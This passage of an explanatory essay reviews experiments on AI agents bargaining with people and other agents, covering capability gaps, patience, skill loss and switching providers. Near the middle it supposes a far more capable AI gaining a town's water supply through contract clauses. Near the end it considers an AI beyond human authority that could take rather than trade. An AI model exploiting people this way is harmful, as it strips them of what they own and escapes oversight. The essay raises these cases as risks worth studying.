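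People with the weaker model did not seem to notice a disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the survey could have missed a modest preference.

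These participants could compare their results from all four markets. Outside the experiment, a person would see only the deal their own agent made. Someone willing to take $20 for the bike would be pleased with $38 and never learn that $65 was possible.

### The price of a weaker negotiator

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and property. The table shows how the price changed when one side used a weaker model instead of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time. In the baseline, both sides used DeepSeek-R1.

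| Weaker model | Price when the weaker model buys | Price when the weaker model sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% higher | 14.1% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% higher | 7.6% lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% higher | 6.9% lower |

A seller with thin margins loses a larger share of its profit than these percentages suggest. If a shop pays 80 for something that normally sells for 100, a 14% fall in the price cuts its profit by 70%. All these models are now old, and the comparison covers only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed.

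AI agents can also outbargain trained people, at least on price. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) matched OpenAI's GPT-5 against business students at the end of a negotiation course. In 68 sessions of haggling over a property, GPT-5 got 60.3% of the gains from the deal. The students were always the sellers, so their role could explain some of GPT-5's advantage. In 40 sessions about a job offer with several terms to settle, the students got 53.8%, a lead that could be due to chance. They had just received extra coaching for that kind of negotiation.

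### Why the more capable side does not always get more

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand would be. The strongest models achieved 98.9% of the possible gains before counting the cost of delay, compared with 91.0% for the weakest.

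How those gains were split depended more on which company made the model. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers got on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. The best Qwen model was highly capable but kept only 27% of the gains when selling to other companies' models.

Patience mattered even more. Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor, and these numbers explained 90% of the variation in the split that their design produced. Bargaining theory predicts a strong effect. In a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns making offers, and a deal is worth less to each of them with every round of delay. If the first side to make an offer has discount factor δ₁ and the other has δ₂, the first side's share is:

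(1 − δ₂) ÷ (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first side gets 53% and the second gets 47%. If the first side's factor rises to 0.99, the second side's share falls to 8%. An AI that lost little by waiting would have this advantage over a person with rent to pay.

An agent can partly make up for its user's impatience. A seller who urgently needs money can tell an agent to bargain as if it had plenty of time, and Liang and Xu found that choosing well how patient the agent acts raised the user's real payoff. The tactic depends on the other side believing it, and any delay still hurts the user.

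Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a tournament in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents that then took part in about 120,000 negotiations. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the results reflect differences in instructions, not model ability. Friendly agents reached more deals but got less from each one, while dominant agents got more.

In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect. The tournament's entrants had days to test and refine their instructions, while Anthropic's employees gave theirs in an interview of less than ten minutes.

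Some agents also fail to use advantages they have. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle over groceries. In some trials, only one side knew the other's price limit. Theory predicts the informed side will get most of the gains, but with all five models the uninformed side did better. When both sides used Claude Sonnet 4.6, uninformed buyers got 70% of the gains. Uninformed agents tended to open with bold offers, while informed agents opened more softly and conceded more.

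This weakness may not last. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model to maximise its profit, which made it a stronger but less honest bargainer. When they trained the buyer and seller together, the results favoured the seller and the total gains shrank.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports that AI agents in simulated markets also paid little attention to their outside options. Some customers kept returning to sellers even though they would have earned more by staying away. A better outside option raises a party's share only if the party or its agent is ready to use it.

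### Deals that leave one side poorer

The claim that trade benefits both sides assumes that each side will refuse a deal that makes it worse off. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's experiment often failed to do this, and in 19.2% of their negotiations one side accepted a contract that lost it money. The rate was 0.6% for mid-strength models and zero for the strongest.

*The Automated but Risky Game* reports similar mistakes by AI shoppers. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its budget in more than 10% of cases. Some agents revealed a generous budget early on, and the seller then persuaded them to pay more than the list price.

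A simple program could catch most of these errors by checking the price against a limit. Contracts between people and a far more capable AI could be much harder to check, because the harm might lie in clauses whose effects no person could foresee. Suppose a town leased land to an AI for a good rent, under terms that slowly gave it control of the local water supply. The town would have agreed to every clause and could still end up worse off, because voluntary trade reliably benefits people only if they can judge what they are agreeing to.

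*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies for unequal agents. The first is to guarantee everyone a basic agent service, but people would then have to trust one AI to protect them from another. The second is to certify agents' abilities, so that people can make sure their agent deals only with similar ones. This could help shoppers, but it would rule out direct trade between people and a far more capable AI.

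### When the other side gains too

A capable agent can also help the people it bargains with. In Zhu, Thain and colleagues' *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each colour was worth different amounts to different players. In one of the three games, players could let an AI trade for them. When some did, those who kept trading for themselves gained 21.6% more, because the AI proposed good trades that people had missed. Even so, 19% of participants liked the option of letting an AI trade for them best, while 44% preferred an AI that only gave advice.

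Sellers can win back part of what AI assistants save buyers. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car-rental market in which language models played the customers, their assistants and the sellers. Half the customers had an assistant that could cancel an unwanted extra charge. This saved them $13.70 per rental day when sellers could not respond, but only $8.70 once sellers could change their prices and fees.

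Customers without an assistant paid about $0.40 more, too little to distinguish from no change. A simpler simulation had predicted an increase of $3.60. But the simulated customers read the fine print on more than 80% of days, far more often than real customers do, so real people without assistants might fare worse.

For now, people may also be tougher on AI than on each other. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled some players as AI, although all were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less, mainly because they got worse terms in the deals that included them.

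The gap was nearly twice as large when two of the three players were labeled human as when only one was. So people might get better terms from AI while they are in the majority, though these players could vote only because the game's rules guaranteed it. The penalty was also about as large when the screen described the AI as acting for a person, so people who send an AI agent to bargain for them could get worse terms.

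### What the rules of the experiments protect

None of these agents could steal the bike, threaten its owner or make the owner's life worse until the owner agreed to sell. If the talks failed, each side kept what it had, so even a perfect negotiator could push a careful opponent no lower than that outside option. The experiments give evidence about who gets the gains from trade, but very little about whether a stronger party would do better by taking what it wants instead of trading.

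These experiments also took place under human authority. Project Deal's agents owned nothing and bargained for employees of the same company, who could have complained to a manager if a colleague had refused to honor a deal. An AI that owned property and answered to nobody would have options other than bargaining.

The differences in ability were also small. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 came from the same company and generation of models, so we can't predict from a loss of an eighth of the price how much people would lose to a far more capable AI. If the law held, people who understood their contracts could lose at most the whole gain from trade, but without the law, people could lose everything they owned.

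### Skills people lose when AI does the work

People's outside options can also get worse without any threat, if they forget how to do things that AI does for them. A break in trade then harms them more, even after they have adapted as well as they can.

The best-known evidence comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths during colonoscopies, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

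If the AI caused this drop, the doctors would miss adenomas in 60 more patients for every 1,000 they examined without it. A hospital that lost the AI would then be worse off than if it had never used it.

But the study did not assign doctors or patients at random. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published objections. Patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas, and the study did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

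Beginners may learn from AI systems. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, though the study followed only six endoscopists.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17% lower on exams taken without it. The drop disappeared among students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers. Students can therefore get help from AI without becoming less able to work alone, but they may prefer the version that gives them the answers.

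In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for AI help more often when it was cheaper, and that those who asked did worse once it was removed. The help may not explain the whole difference, because weaker players may have asked more often. But if cheap help does weaken skills, an AI provider could make people more dependent by charging less, much as Germany made its suppliers more dependent in the 1930s by paying them more.

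### How easily people can change providers

A competing provider can limit the harm from losing an AI system, even after people have lost skills. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 colonoscopies a month, and its doctors have lost as much skill as the Polish study suggests. If its AI provider withdrew and a rival replaced the system within a week, doctors would miss adenomas in about 14 more patients than they would have before using AI. If there were no rival and the doctors took a year to recover their skills, the number could reach 720.

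Common technical standards make it easier to switch between AI systems. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes several, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to outside tools, and Google's Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate with each other. For simple errands, a new agent may also need little time to get to know its user, since the interviews for Project Deal took less than ten minutes. A company that had built its procedures around one model would have much more to redo.

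Switching models can also change the terms people get. When Liang and Xu paired the best models from different companies and reversed which one was selling, the split moved by 7 to 18 percentage points. A firm could therefore switch to an equally capable model and end up paying its suppliers more.

Competition helps only if buyers compare offers, and AI agents have been poor at this. Bansal and colleagues built a simulated market in which agents for 100 customers chose among 300 businesses. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

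When the agents saw 100 search results instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may search better, but competition among AI providers would do little to protect people who let an agent choose their provider if the agent accepted the first offer.

### What AI still needs from people

Project Deal's agents could agree to sell a snowboard, but a person had to own it and bring it to the office. The agents also made mistakes that their users would probably have caught. One bought its user the same snowboard he already had, and another talked about moving into a new home. Liang and Xu point out that companies that use AI for purchasing often add human approval and other checks.

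People also run the chip factories and power stations that AI depends on, so at present AI could not run for long without human workers. This dependence gives people far more leverage than they had in any of the bargaining experiments, where an agent that failed to reach an agreement lost only the gains from that deal. A better test of human bargaining power would make the agents buy their computing time from people, then gradually let them produce their own. Researchers could then see whether people got worse terms as soon as the agents were able to produce computing time, or only once they started doing so.
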